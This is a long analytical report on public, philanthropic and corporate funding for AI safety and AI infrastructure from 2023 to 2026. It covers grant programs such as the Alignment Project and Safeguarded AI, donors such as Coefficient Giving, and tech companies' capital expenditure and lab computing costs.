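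The venture capital should also be counted separately from grants. Companies that apply may receive it in exchange for a share of the business, and the investor hopes to make a profit. A partner may also have given no money. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* mentions Renaissance Philanthropy only as helping to administer OpenAI's grant.

AISI announced £27 million, OpenAI announced $7.5 million (£5.6 million), and CIFAR announced C$1 million, as Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. The partners' announcements add up to about £33 million, but AISI's figure probably already includes the other two. A combined list of British and Canadian projects would also count four grants twice, because CIFAR includes those Alignment Project grants among the 16 projects in its own program with the Canadian institute.

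There may be two more overlaps. AISI lists more than £15 million for grants among its own resources, which matches the project's launch total. If it is the same money, AISI's figure includes its partners' contributions. ARIA, a British research funder and another partner in the project, may have paid its share out of the £59 million for its Safeguarded AI program.

### From available to awarded

In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* presented the £27 million as money now available. In March, the AI minister told Parliament that the project was distributing "up to £27m" (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). The best evidence of what the partners awarded is the project's website, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, which now reports that over £27 million went to more than 60 projects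 in the first round. That is about £450,000 per project. The Canadian projects are much smaller, at C$165,000 (about £90,000) for the first year.

AISI spends the money it awards gradually, paying monthly in arrears once researchers have reported on their progress, and projects can last up to two years. It recommended only four to six months for projects that it funds directly, perhaps so that they would finish before its spending authority lapsed in March. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* said that applicants would learn the results in November 2025, early enough for a four-month project to finish by March. The government did not announce the grants until February 20, 2026, although it may have told the winners sooner.

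The same announcement promised a second round that summer. AISI has since dropped that round and says a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The partners therefore appear to have awarded everything they had raised.

### A safety program that turned to cybersecurity

The largest single sum is the £59 million for Safeguarded AI. It comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body the UK government set up to fund ambitious, risky research. The original plan was to let people use powerful AI only with mathematical guarantees of safety. Researchers would write a formal model of the setting in which an AI system would act, such as an electricity grid, and define what counts as safe there. The system would then have to prove that its actions met the definition, and a simple program would check the proof.

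ARIA divided the work into three parts. The first covers the mathematical tools, for which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, most of them at British universities. Alessandro Abate of Oxford, now the EU AI Office's lead scientific adviser, leads one of the projects. The second was an £18 million award for a single non-profit to develop the machine learning. In the third, nine teams worked on practical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team interviewed more than 80 people in the drug industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains.

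In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine learning part. General AI models had improved so quickly that ARIA thought it more useful to extend the tools than to build a specialized AI system to use them. ARIA had already planned to pay up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals for the £18 million, so some researchers had prepared bids before the cancellation.

ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of practical projects but let the existing ones finish. It had expected that companies might not make risky AI systems openly available, which would have left room for a safer, restricted way to use them. ARIA now considers that expectation wrong and has moved the practical work to cybersecurity.

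ARIA opened a £20 million call for proposals for the new direction in May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*, 2026). Three to six teams will use AI to write important software together with a proof that it is secure, and another team will try to break the results every eight weeks. Each building team will get about £2.5–3.5 million and the attacking team £2–3 million, so the awards could total from about £9.5 million to £24 million, compared with the £20 million announced.

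ARIA planned to choose the first teams by the end of July and start work in September. It now accepts applications on a rolling basis, but still says on its funding page that it will name the first winners "in the coming months".

The £20 million is mainly AI-related security spending, because the teams will use AI to protect ordinary software. Some may work on the software that runs AI models, but that work also protects against attackers and does little to show whether a model itself is dangerous. About a third of the £59 million therefore no longer falls in the narrow category, although the announced total has not changed. If the program runs from 2024 through November 2027, when the cybersecurity projects end, it costs roughly £15 million a year.

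### The United States and other countries

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science, published its call for proposals *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) in February 2023. This was three months after the release of ChatGPT, and no government yet had an AI safety institute. Open Philanthropy, a large private funder of AI safety work, and the related foundation Good Ventures were partners in the program. ExecutiveGov reported that 11 projects shared $10.9 million, or about $1 million each. They included work on safer reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Much of this research is on the reliability of machine learning in general, so it fits better under broad safety spending.

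NSF described the $10.9 million as its own investment, but Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program. If all of that went to these 11 projects, the government paid $5.9 million, a little over half. HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* lists an estimated $20 million for the whole program, which had a second deadline in January 2024. The $10.9 million may therefore cover only one of two rounds, so the gap is not evidence that NSF spent less than planned. This could be checked in NSF's public award database, which lists individual grants.

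A newer American plan could be larger. NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency, are preparing AI Forge, a program of university grants of about $750,000 to $3 million for up to a year (Granted AI). In June 2026 they were still asking universities about their expertise and computing facilities, a step before calling for proposals, so there are no awards to count yet.

Canada's four Alignment Project grants fund varied research. One team will use game theory to limit bad behavior when several AI systems work together, and another will use statistics to estimate failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch. A third will study whether retraining a model after release reliably corrects it, and the fourth will use simulated physics data to study how AI learns. CIFAR funded each team for one year, with a possible second. The first year costs C$660,000 in total. Extending all four grants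 would bring that to C$1.32 million, more than the C$1 million pledged.

Australia's institute also supports the Alignment Project, but has not published its share. The EU AI Office uses its model evaluation contracts to buy specific tests and workshops, whereas a grant normally supports research that the applicants propose. Singapore's institute is part of a university and South Korea's is part of a public laboratory, so money can reach researchers there without an open competition. The shortage of comparable grant figures for the EU and Asia does not show that their governments fund little safety research.

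| Program | Announced | Documented awards | Number of awards | Main category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | £8.5m | At most £4m | 20 | Broad |
| Challenge Fund | £5m | Unavailable | Unavailable | Mixed |
| Alignment Project | £15m, later £27m, including private money | Over £27m | More than 60 | Narrow |
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | Total unavailable | At least 31 | Narrow, now partly AI-related security |
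| NSF's safety program | $20m (estimate), including private money | $10.9m | 11 | Broad |

Published award figures for the four British programs account for about £31 million of the £99.5 million. ARIA has certainly awarded more, but it gives no total for its 31 theory and practical projects.

### Did good proposals go without money?

Applicants had poor odds in both AISI programs that published results:

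| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 300 | More than 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | 101 |
| Funded | 20 | 60 |
| Funded, as a share of applications | Under 7% | Under 8% |
| Funded, as a share of the shortlist | 24% | 59% |

A low success rate alone is little evidence of a shortage of money, since many proposals may have been weak or off topic. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is better evidence, because OpenAI said the money would pay for more of the proposals that reviewers had already approved, without changing the selection process. So without the $7.5 million, some approved projects would have had to wait or look elsewhere for funding. At the average of £450,000 per project, OpenAI's share pays for about 12 projects, and the whole £12 million added after the launch pays for about 27. On that estimate, the original £15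 million would have funded only a little over half of the 60 projects.

The Systemic AI Safety Grants probably left good work unfunded too. More than 150 reviewers helped choose a shortlist of 82 proposals, and 62 of those proposals received no grant. Funding all 62 at the maximum of £200,000 each would have cost £12.4 million. Funding the 41 unsuccessful proposals on the Alignment Project's shortlist at that programme's average grant would have cost another £18.5 million. The two shortlists therefore represent at most about £31 million of unmet demand, less than half of AISI's annual budget. Some of those proposals surely deserved to be rejected, and other funders may have paid for some of the rest.

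The evidence is weaker beyond the shortlists. Nearly nine in ten Alignment Project applications did not get past the first stage, where AISI judged them on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's abilities. This could mean that capable researchers are scarce. But if AISI kept to its timetable, staff had only a week after the application deadline to finish sorting more than 800 applications, and may well have missed some good ones.

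The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so interest extends beyond a few specialist groups. AISI wanted newcomers, and its grants to economists and physicists suggest that it can attract established scientists from other fields. People without a research record had less chance, because AISI asked for evidence that applicants had already delivered relevant work. Its rules also favored teams that were ready to start, since projects would normally begin within about two weeks of signing an agreement. When a questioner pointed out during the application period that this left no time to recruit, AISI replied that applicants could add hiring time to their schedules.

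Supervision also limits the program's size. Each shortlisted applicant worked with an AISI researcher on the full proposal, and funded projects typically have monthly calls with one. With 60 projects, that is about 60 calls a month for an institute with just over 100 technical staff, who also have to test new models. A much larger program would need more staff or have less contact with each team.

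I think there was a modest shortage of money. The funders could have supported several dozen more projects without lowering their standards much. The application numbers do not show that they could have spent ten times as much equally well.

### Safety research under other labels

Program records miss safety research that governments fund through general AI grants. The £54 million for AI research that UKRI announced in *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges* included £2 million for 42 business studies on adopting "trusted and responsible AI". The £2 million could count as broad safety spending. Leaving it out because it is part of a general program would be a smaller mistake than counting the whole £54 million because the announcement's title contains "secure".

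Finding such work requires reading the descriptions of individual grants, which can be misleading. A mathematician may do useful safety research without using the word, or may add "safety" to an existing project because a new fund is offering money for it. AISI tried to address the second problem in the Challenge Fund by asking for research that would not happen without the grant. But applicants have an incentive to say they need the grant, and readers cannot tell from a list of awards whether this was true.

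## What philanthropic grant records show

Private donors committed roughly $430 million to $510 million to AI safety in 2025, about three times what governments planned to spend on narrow safety work. In 2023 the two sums were close. Most of the private money comes through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

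### The main funders

Open Philanthropy's grant database showed about $46 million for AI safety in 2023. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists totals of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025, and over $1 billion expected for 2026, including $352 million in August. These totals cover technical research, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and starting organizations). The 2023 category may have been narrower, so part of the increase to $168 million could come from a change in what Coefficient counts.

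The 2026 figure is hard to reconcile with Coefficient's overall giving. The Next Web (2026) reported that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion that year, including $1 billion to global health charities. Biosecurity had already received more than $150 million by September. That leaves at most $850 million for AI safety, farm animals and everything else, unless the $2 billion excludes some multi-year commitments counted in the AI figure.

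The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by the crowdfunding platform Manifund, gives figures for most of the other funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. About 86% of its 2025 grants went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, often to individuals, until it closed in August 2026. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors, while Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation make grants themselves.

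| Funder ($ millions) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 46 | 168 | 351 | Over 1,000 |
| SFF, all causes | 33 | 41 | 35 | 64 |
| LTFF and its successor, all causes | 5–6 | 5–6 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Longview Philanthropy | No figure | At most about 30 | Over 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | No figure | No figure | 30 | Up to 100 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | No figure | No figure | 15 | 25–40 |
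| Schmidt Sciences | No figure | No figure | 10 | 20 |
| Future of Life Institute | No figure | No figure | 7 | No figure |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | No figure | No figure | 100 |
| OpenAI Foundation | No figure | No figure | 0 | 130–250 |

The last column is much less reliable than the others. Longview has taken down the page with its $200 million target, and Macroscopic's $100 million also covers areas outside AI. As of November 1, Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, had announced no winners from its three 2026 calls for AI safety proposals.

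The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could become the second-largest funder. In 2025 it gave about $41 million, none of it for AI safety; $40.5 million went to 208 American community groups (OpenAI Foundation, *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, 2026). In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion within a year, but for medical research and economic programs as well as what it calls AI resilience (Beaty, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026).

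In June the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants. Manifund guesses that the year's total will reach $250 million. The foundation says resilience covers testing AI models, which is narrow safety work, but also protection against natural disease outbreaks. It had published no list of these grants by November 1, so the share going to narrow safety work is unknown.

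### How field-wide estimates are built

Overviews of AI safety funding appear regularly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where many people in the field discuss their work. The people who compile them usually download the large funders' grant databases, pick out the AI safety grants, subtract money that one funder passed to another, and add guesses for funders that publish nothing. Each step can lead to large differences between estimates. Early estimates came to about $9 million for 2017 and $40 million for 2019.

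Late publication of grants can reverse the apparent trend in giving. *Historical EA funding data* (Jacco, 2025) estimated giving across the effective altruism movement, including global health and animal welfare, and first found a steady decline since 2022. Adding unpublished grants and more funders contradicted that finding. One reader calculated that Open Philanthropy's public database might be missing up to half of the organization's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

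The records for 2026 are also incomplete. By mid-October, Coefficient's database listed $287 million in grants for the year from its two relevant funds, less than Coefficient says it committed in August alone. The database was missing Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for the research organization Resolution. Listed totals can also fall. The 2025 total for one of the funds dropped from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants.

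As grants grow, annual totals depend more on whether grants are counted when they are awarded or when they are paid. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and the research group Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three. Counted by grant date, all $138 million falls in 2026. Spread evenly over their terms, the two grants come to about $58 million in each of the first two years. By late September the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grants for all purposes but had paid out less than $200 million.

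Estimates also differ in whether they include policy work. The description of Coefficient's $351 million for 2025 lists technical, security and fieldbuilding work but not policy. Its two public funds total $409 million, but one of them also pays for work on other catastrophic risks. Tallinn's priorities for SFF include liability laws and limits on AI development, so excluding governance work would noticeably reduce SFF's total.

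Some funders give money to other funders to distribute, so adding up every organization's grants would count some dollars twice. For example, Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organization, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot has since made grants of its own. The LTFF sent about $2 million of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a new joint fund that expects to distribute $45 million in its first round.

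A public database called Trace, launched in August 2026, was built to bring the records together. It covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding at launch, according to *Announcing Trace*, and $3.5 billion by November. Manifund's *Trace* (2026) warns that AI assigned most of the subject labels and that some funders' totals are guesses. Its estimate for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2026 is $25 million, while the forecast in the same organization's bulletin is $40 million. Trace's total also includes AISI's grants, so it covers more than private money.

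### Did public money ever overtake philanthropy?

The table below compares the two by year. The lower philanthropic figures for 2024 and 2025 leave out Longview and other intermediaries, whose grants might repeat money counted elsewhere. The SFF estimates apply the 2025 AI share to every year. The lower figure for 2026 combines SFF with the $850 million maximum for Coefficient, and the higher one is the sum of the expected totals in Manifund's bulletin.

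The public figures combine the budgets of AISI, the US center at NIST, and the Canadian, Singaporean and Australian institutes with the estimate for the EU's safety unit and ARIA's Safeguarded AI program. The higher figure for 2025 adds the largest possible public share of the Alignment Project. Financial-year budgets appear under the year in which most of the money became available.

| Year | Philanthropic commitments | Public narrow safety budgets | Ratio |
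|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $80m | About $62m | 1.3 to 1 |
| 2024 | $210m–$245m | About $110m | About 2 to 1 |
| 2025 | $430m–$510m | $140m–$170m | 2.5–3.6 to 1 |
| 2026 | $0.9bn–$1.85bn | $130m–$200m | 4.5–14 to 1 |

The philanthropic total for 2024 may be far too low. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, roughly two to three times the combined giving of the funders in the table. Donors whose giving is unpublished or a wider definition of AI safety could explain the gap.

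Public money for AI safety probably did not exceed philanthropy in any year, though 2023 is uncertain. The UK taskforce's full £100 million (about $125 million) was more than that year's private grants, but it was for two years, and not all of it was for safety.

The table overstates philanthropy relative to public money because it spreads governments' multi-year sums over time but not donors'. If Coefficient's grants last two and a half years on average, its 2023 and 2024 commitments would have paid out about $86 million in 2024. Adding the other funders brings the philanthropic total to between $130 million and $160 million, still somewhat above the public total of $110 million. In 2025, payments from Coefficient's 2024 and 2025 commitments alone would have been about $208 million, more than that year's public total. Budgets for the South Korean, Japanese, French and Chinese institutes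 are missing, but they would have to be very large to change which total is larger in 2025 or 2026.

Under the broad definition, public money may have exceeded philanthropy in 2023. NIST's AI work outside the center cost about $41 million in fiscal 2025. If it cost as much in fiscal 2023, that work and the government's share of NSF's first safety grants would have brought the public total to about $110 million, compared with $80 million in private grants. By 2024 the broad public total was around $160 million, and philanthropy was again larger.

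Even the lead in 2023 is doubtful, because the $80 million leaves out foundations that fund work on fairness and the social effects of AI. Humanity AI, a $500 million coalition of funders, is a recent example. Its first $18 million in grants excluded technical alignment research, according to Granted AI's *Humanity AI's First $18M*. Public money in universities' general research grants is just as hard to count, so neither broad total is complete enough to show which was larger in 2023.

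### Who gets the money, and how quickly

Governments spend most of their money for narrowly defined AI safety on their own testing teams. Philanthropists mostly fund independent organizations, and can also pay for policy campaigns and very small projects that a public agency would struggle to support. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) recounts that four Manifund grantmakers gave a combined $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution. Manifund chose this example to raise money, so it is weak evidence about the typical small grant.

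Donors can also move much faster than governments. Coefficient took 12 days from its first conversation with the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for an institute he founded, which will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grant investigator. BlueDot decides on grants of up to $20,000 in five days on average. AISI took about seven months from opening the Alignment Project to announcing its grants.

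But private funders that run large open competitions can be slow too. Applications for SFF's main 2026 round closed on April 22, and the recommendations came out on September 30. The head of the company that runs the process admitted that it had caused confusion and delays. Private grants can also be as competitive as public ones. Grantmaking.ai, a small fund run by Manifund, supported 33 of 581 applications, or under 6%, compared with 7–8% in AISI's two programs.

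Philanthropic money is highly concentrated, with Coefficient providing 69% to 82% of the 2025 total in the table. Coefficient directed more than $1 billion across all causes that year, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a research center on philanthropy, that over $200 million of this came from donors other than her and Moskovitz. If the split is similar for AI, the couple paid for more than half of all philanthropic AI safety work.

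SFF's growth has made the field look more diverse than it is. SFF recommended $63.1 million in grants in its 2026 main round, nearly twice its 2025 total. Of this, $34.1 million came from Tallinn, about as much as SFF distributed in 2025, and $29.0 million came from Moskovitz, who also funds Lightcone Commons.

Coefficient regards this dependence as a problem. It argued in 2025 that other donors could correct its blind spots and support groups that Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, would not. It also admitted that it had been slow to see how much more valuable technical safety research had become because of progress in AI. Many of its grantees want no single source to provide half or more of their money, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept another from Good Ventures.

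Public money for narrow safety work is also concentrated, with British programs accounting for about three-quarters of the 2025 total. A British spending review could therefore reduce public funding as much as a change of mind by Tuna and Moskovitz could reduce private funding. These cuts would have separate causes, so an organization with both kinds of funding is safer than one with only one kind.

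### Displacement, imitation or attraction?

Total private giving rose about fivefold or sixfold by 2025. If public money had displaced it, donors should have cut back after 2023 or shifted to other causes. Two funders did shrink: SFF's total fell by $6 million in 2025, and the LTFF's grants dropped from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million. But the LTFF's managers blamed its closure partly on institutional obstacles to funding individuals, companies and policy-related work, and did not cite competition from government.

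Giving might still have risen faster without the institutes. The best available evidence on this is what funders say about their decisions. Coefficient says it is expanding in 2026 mainly because it thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and because it wants organizations to be ready for a wave of new donations. Neither reason involves public budgets. It also says that the main limit on its work is a shortage of its own staff rather than of good projects.

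Governments more often followed private funders, using or developing work that private money had supported at an early stage. Open Philanthropy had been making grants in the field for years when the first institute opened, and it had already contributed money to NSF's safety program of February 2023. Coefficient's grants helped produce Cybench and LAB-Bench, which test models' cyber and biological abilities and are now standard in pre-release evaluations. Redwood's research on controlling AI systems continues at AISI.

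Some evidence suggests that public programs also attract private money. Companies and charities contribute to the Alignment Project, and the AI Biosecurity Lab hopes for donations. In 2026, ARIA joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and other partners in a call for research on the safety of interacting AI agents, worth up to $10 million in total. But a joint program can redirect donations from other safety work. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a partner in the Alignment Project, exists to fill urgent funding gaps and would probably have spent its share on such work anyway. OpenAI's contribution is more likely to be new money for outside researchers, though OpenAI might have run its own grant program instead.

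Governments and philanthropies may compete more for people than for projects. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was previously AISI's chief scientist. Coefficient encourages grantees to offer higher salaries to attract top talent, and its $160 million grant to Resolution is nearly twice AISI's annual budget. If philanthropy keeps growing at its present rate, governments could find it harder to staff their institutes, even though both want the same research done.

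### Wealth that is not yet grants

The OpenAI Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Its grants that year were 0.02% of that. By early December 2026, it had approved $1 billion over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Giving away 1% of its holdings each year would take $1.67 billion, but the foundation has not promised to do that or to spend any fixed share on safety.

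Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, Fortune reported in October 2026. At the company's market value of roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, a founder with 1% of the shares would be promising $14 billion, about 160 times AISI's annual budget. None of this money belongs in a total for 2026, because the pledges have no fixed timetable and are not specifically for AI safety, and the value of the shares will change before the founders give them away.

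Earlier cases justify that caution. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021. Its grants for 2025 came to $7.08 million, though it also spends money on other things. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety but has since removed the figure from its website. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. It closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt, and many recipients of its later grants had to return the money.

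Still, the prospect of new wealth is already changing budgets. Coefficient's chief executive discussed a possible $40 billion boom in Silicon Valley philanthropy with Smith (2026). If much more money is coming, a dollar given today is worth more than one given in two years, because organizations need time to hire and plan before they can use large gifts well. EA Funds (2026) made a similar case for early grants when it launched the LTFF's successor. Part of the rise in 2026 may therefore come from donors giving earlier than they otherwise would have, and the rise could slow if the new wealth does not arrive.

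Money from AI fortunes also raises questions about independence. The OpenAI Foundation wants to pay for independent testing of AI models, but most of its wealth depends on OpenAI's success. Astralis accepts no donations from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient invests in some AI companies but by default donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither it nor Good Ventures profits from the policies it funds.

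## What company accounts show about investment in AI and in safety

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets. No frontier lab is known to publish its annual safety spending. Company accounts are therefore a fairly good guide to investment in AI, as long as overlapping figures aren't counted twice, but a very poor guide to safety spending.

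### Four figures that overlap

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented their computing from companies that own data centers, and this rent is a running cost in their accounts. Money raised from investors is cash a company receives for its shares, and it may go unspent for years. An announced commitment is a promise to buy or rent computing.

Suppose investors put $10 billion into a lab, which then signs a five-year contract for $10 billion of computing. A cloud company spends $8 billion on a data center to fulfill the contract, and the lab pays $2 billion in rent in the first year. The four figures add up to $30 billion, but the only data center built cost $8 billion. Adding the next year's rent would overstate the investment further, because the cloud company uses the rent to recover what it spent on the building and chips.

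The same money can also appear in company accounts more than once. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing, compete with it, own shares in it and buy its products. If Google buys Anthropic shares, Anthropic can spend the cash on renting Google's computers, and Google can spend that rent on another data center. The same dollars then count as investment raised, computing costs and capital expenditure.

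Capital expenditure is the best of the four measures for showing how much new infrastructure companies build in a year. A lab's computing costs better show how much computing it uses, including for research.

### Capital expenditure since 2023

The 2026 forecasts below for the four largest spenders come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a blogger's tally of company results. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same combined range. The earlier figures come from the companies' annual and quarterly reports. Microsoft's figures are for calendar years and include long-term leases of equipment and buildings. The total excludes Oracle's figures because they are for financial years ending in May.

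| Company ($ billions) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Total of the four | About 154 | About 250 | About 413 | 720–740 |
| Oracle | 9 | 7 | 21 | About 50 |

The four companies expect to spend nearly five times as much in 2026 as they did in 2023. They had already spent over $515 billion by the end of September. To reach their forecasts, they need to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter, about as much as the record $210 billion they spent in the third. In January they had forecast about $640 billion for the year. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

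Oracle's last figure is the forecast it gave in December 2025 for the year ending May 2026. Of the five companies, Oracle has increased its spending by the largest percentage since 2024, partly because it builds data centers for OpenAI.

Not all of this money is for AI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and delivery equipment. Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, or 65%. Fitzgerald gives the share as over 73%, perhaps because he left some leases out of the total. AWS also runs ordinary websites and databases. ABC News' *Amazon to boost spending on AI and other technology by $20 billion* (2026) describes the company's capital spending on technology as mostly for AI, without giving a percentage.

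Alphabet said that the "vast majority" of its third-quarter spending was on technical infrastructure to support its investments in AI. About 65% of the infrastructure money went to servers and networking equipment, and the rest to data centers. But it is hard to separate spending on AI from other spending, because the same servers can run Google's search engine, which now includes AI, or store customers' files. Meta's spending is hard to separate for a similar reason, because the company uses AI to choose which advertisements and posts to show people.

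The four companies' AI spending can only be estimated as a range. If AI accounts for 60% to 90% of their forecast spending, it comes to roughly $430 billion to $670 billion in 2026. Attributing all spending above the 2023 level to the AI boom gives about $566 billion to $586 billion. This second estimate leaves out AI spending that was already under way in 2023 and counts growth in other business as AI spending, but it falls near the middle of the first range.

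Capital expenditure can also exclude data centers that companies arrange for others to build. Meta will own 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion in total, and will lease them when they open in 2028 and 2029. The other owners will pay about $33 billion of this, and that amount should not appear in Meta's capital expenditure. Fitzgerald was unsure whether Meta's 20% share would appear there either.

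### What the labs spend on computing and research

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, contains the most detailed accounts available for a lab that rents most of its computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the figures for the first half of the year. For the third quarter, Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) gives revenue, and Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, gives computing costs.

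| Period | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.3bn | $1.2bn |
| First half of 2026 | $8.9bn | $16.3bn |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10bn | $17.0bn |

Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023. Its computing costs have since grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Part of the latest rise reflects higher prices. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which costs considerably more than computing under its long contracts. Spending is therefore an imperfect measure of how much computing a lab uses.

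It is less clear how much went to research. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion and the cost of computing and infrastructure for research at $9.7 billion. The research figure exceeds Anthropic's total computing and infrastructure expense of $8.9 billion, so it probably covers all research and development, including salaries. Subtracting the $2.4 billion for serving customers from the $8.9 billion total leaves at least $6.5 billion of computing for other purposes, presumably mostly research and training new models.

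OpenAI had not published comparable accounts, but the journalist Ed Zitron made its audited results for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion that year. It paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

Those payments, nearly $17 billion, are only a rough measure of OpenAI's computing costs because they leave out other suppliers and may include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion for research and development. Both labs therefore seem to have used most of their computing to develop models, although serving customers may take a larger share as their revenue grows.

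Google DeepMind is harder to assess because it is part of Alphabet. Its computing is mixed with that of Google's other businesses, and the capital expenditure figures above already include its data centers.

### Money raised and money promised

Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026 is widely known as an $81 billion sale, but that was only the base offering. The final amounts come from the announcement by Anthropic (2026):

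| Part of the sale | Shares, at $83 each | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Base offering | 980 million | $81.3bn |
| Additional shares bought by the underwriters | 147 million | $12.2bn |
| Private sale to chip and cloud companies | 313 million | $26.0bn |
| Total | 1,440 million | $119.5bn |

About $2.0 billion went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. Anthropic received the other $117.6 billion, before fees. At the time of the sale, it had raised this money but had not yet spent any of it on AI. The buyers in the private sale included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, so some of the money may return to them as payments for chips and computing.

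The size of the offering also depended on investor demand in the final days. On November 17, Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for about $58 billion to $64 billion (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Within days the base offering grew to $81 billion, while Anthropic's computing costs stayed the same.

A company can hold the money it raises for a long time before spending it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of the prospectus, found that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The company had spent more than the $10 billion difference, because customers' payments had covered much of its computing. Adding up its funding rounds would have overstated its spending in some years and could understate it in others.

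Commitments are even further from annual spending. Forlini counted $542 billion to $567 billion of them in Anthropic's October prospectus. Kahn counted at least $475 billion for cloud computing, or up to $750 billion including chip leases, while Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. A week later, after further deals, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, Rijo reported.

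These totals cover different contracts and periods, and some contracts last up to 20 years. At its third-quarter spending rate of nearly $40 billion a year, Anthropic would need more than 22 years to spend $895 billion. It plans to grow well beyond that rate, and will owe much of the $895 billion even if its customers leave.

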